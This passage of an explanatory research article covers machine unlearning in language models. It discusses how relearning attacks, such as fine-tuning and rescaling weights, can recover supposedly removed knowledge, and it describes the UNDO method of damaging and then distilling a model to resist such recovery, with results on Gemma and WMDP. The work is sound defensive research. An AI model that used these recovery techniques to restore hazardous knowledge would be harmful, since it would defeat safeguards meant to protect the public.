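The method had the opposite effect on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Tran and Woo trained not to produce nude pictures. Adding noise and gradient ascent to two existing unlearning methods shortened the delay from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507. They attribute this to relearning with the Adam optimiser, which an attacker could also use, instead of plain gradient descent.

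Even a truly slow relearning curve is limited evidence that knowledge was removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling a model's weights can make relearning faster or slower without changing the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues choose among ten learning rates, which compensates for some of these differences, but not for a rescaling that affects some layers more than others.

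### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' results with the second student suggest a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distill the unlearned model by training a fresh network on its outputs. A developer would not have a retrained model to copy, so the researchers used models unlearned with gradient difference, an entropy loss or RMU as teachers. The fresh students relearned Korean and arithmetic much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model.

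A good teacher for distillation has to keep the wanted skills and lose the unwanted ones. The original arithmetic model scored about 87% on both addition and subtraction, which were to be kept, and multiplication and division, which were to be removed. After unlearning with the entropy loss, the model scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. With RMU, the scores were 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that model was less resistant to relearning than the entropy-loss student.

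Distillation works because the student receives the teacher's outputs and none of its weights. If an added vector turns everything the teacher writes about a topic into noise, the student can copy only the noise. But knowledge that still shows in the outputs could pass to the student. Suppose the teacher is the three-class model and the student knows nothing about class 1, so it gives each class a probability of one third. If the teacher's logits have shrunk to a hundredth of their original size, the student's KL loss on this example is 0.00014, and training will barely change it. If the teacher's logits have flipped, the loss is 0.45, and the student has to learn to recognise class 1 to reduce it. Flipping the student's logits would then reveal the right answer, as it would in the teacher.

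The experiments showed no sign of this problem. Gradient difference had raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35, far above the roughly 12.5 expected from guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The teacher was therefore confidently wrong, which could in principle reveal the right answers, but its student still relearned slowly. With so many possible tokens, knowing that one is wrong reveals little about which one is right.

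### UNDO: damaging the network, then repairing it

Training a fresh network costs about as much as pretraining. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, saves some of that by starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unl + αβ·N.

N is a fresh random initialisation, α sets the amount of damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. The student is a new network when α = β = 1 and the unlearned model itself when α = 0. Distillation from the undamaged model then continues until the student reaches 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

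More damage made the models more resistant, but repairing them took more compute. In the language task, resistance grew roughly in proportion to compute, and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO made models as resistant as retraining did, with 60–80% of the compute.

The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without any noise also worked. This is surprising, because shrinking multiplies every weight by 1 − α, which anyone can undo by division. Even with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student starts with 0.4 of each old weight and only 0.06 of a random one, so the old pattern is still easy to see if the old and random weights are similar in size before scaling. The damage therefore erases little, but it stops the network from working, and distillation then overwrites old weights as it rebuilds the retained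 skills.

Some of the old pattern could survive the repair. Lee and colleagues' later attacks on Gemma models included shrinking the weights slightly further before fine-tuning, but not scaling them back up. Adding that test would take little compute.

### When the cost is worth paying

Lee and colleagues count training steps, which overstates the compute saved because each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a full training step, so with a teacher of the same size, 60–80% of the steps needed for retraining takes roughly 80–107% of the compute. The larger saving is in labelling, because a developer who retrains has to find all the unwanted text in the pretraining data, whereas unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of that data.

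The WMDP test of UNDO shows what happens when a developer has too little compute for the full repair. The test used Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and distilled it on 300 million, or 0.015% as many. The table shows the repaired model's accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Damage α (no noise) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
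| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

For Gemma, the researchers had to settle for α = 0.25. UNDO still slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. In the small models, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same percentages of Gemma's pretraining data would be 400–700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used.

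Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the teacher first adds little to their costs. However, Lee and colleagues tested only students the same size as their teachers. A company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning may find ordinary suppression good enough, provided it also withstands clever prompts. The full cost is easiest to justify for a model with public weights and seriously dangerous knowledge, since the developer can't recall it after release. If the developer has not yet trained the model and can identify the dangerous text, leaving that text out of the training data is simpler.
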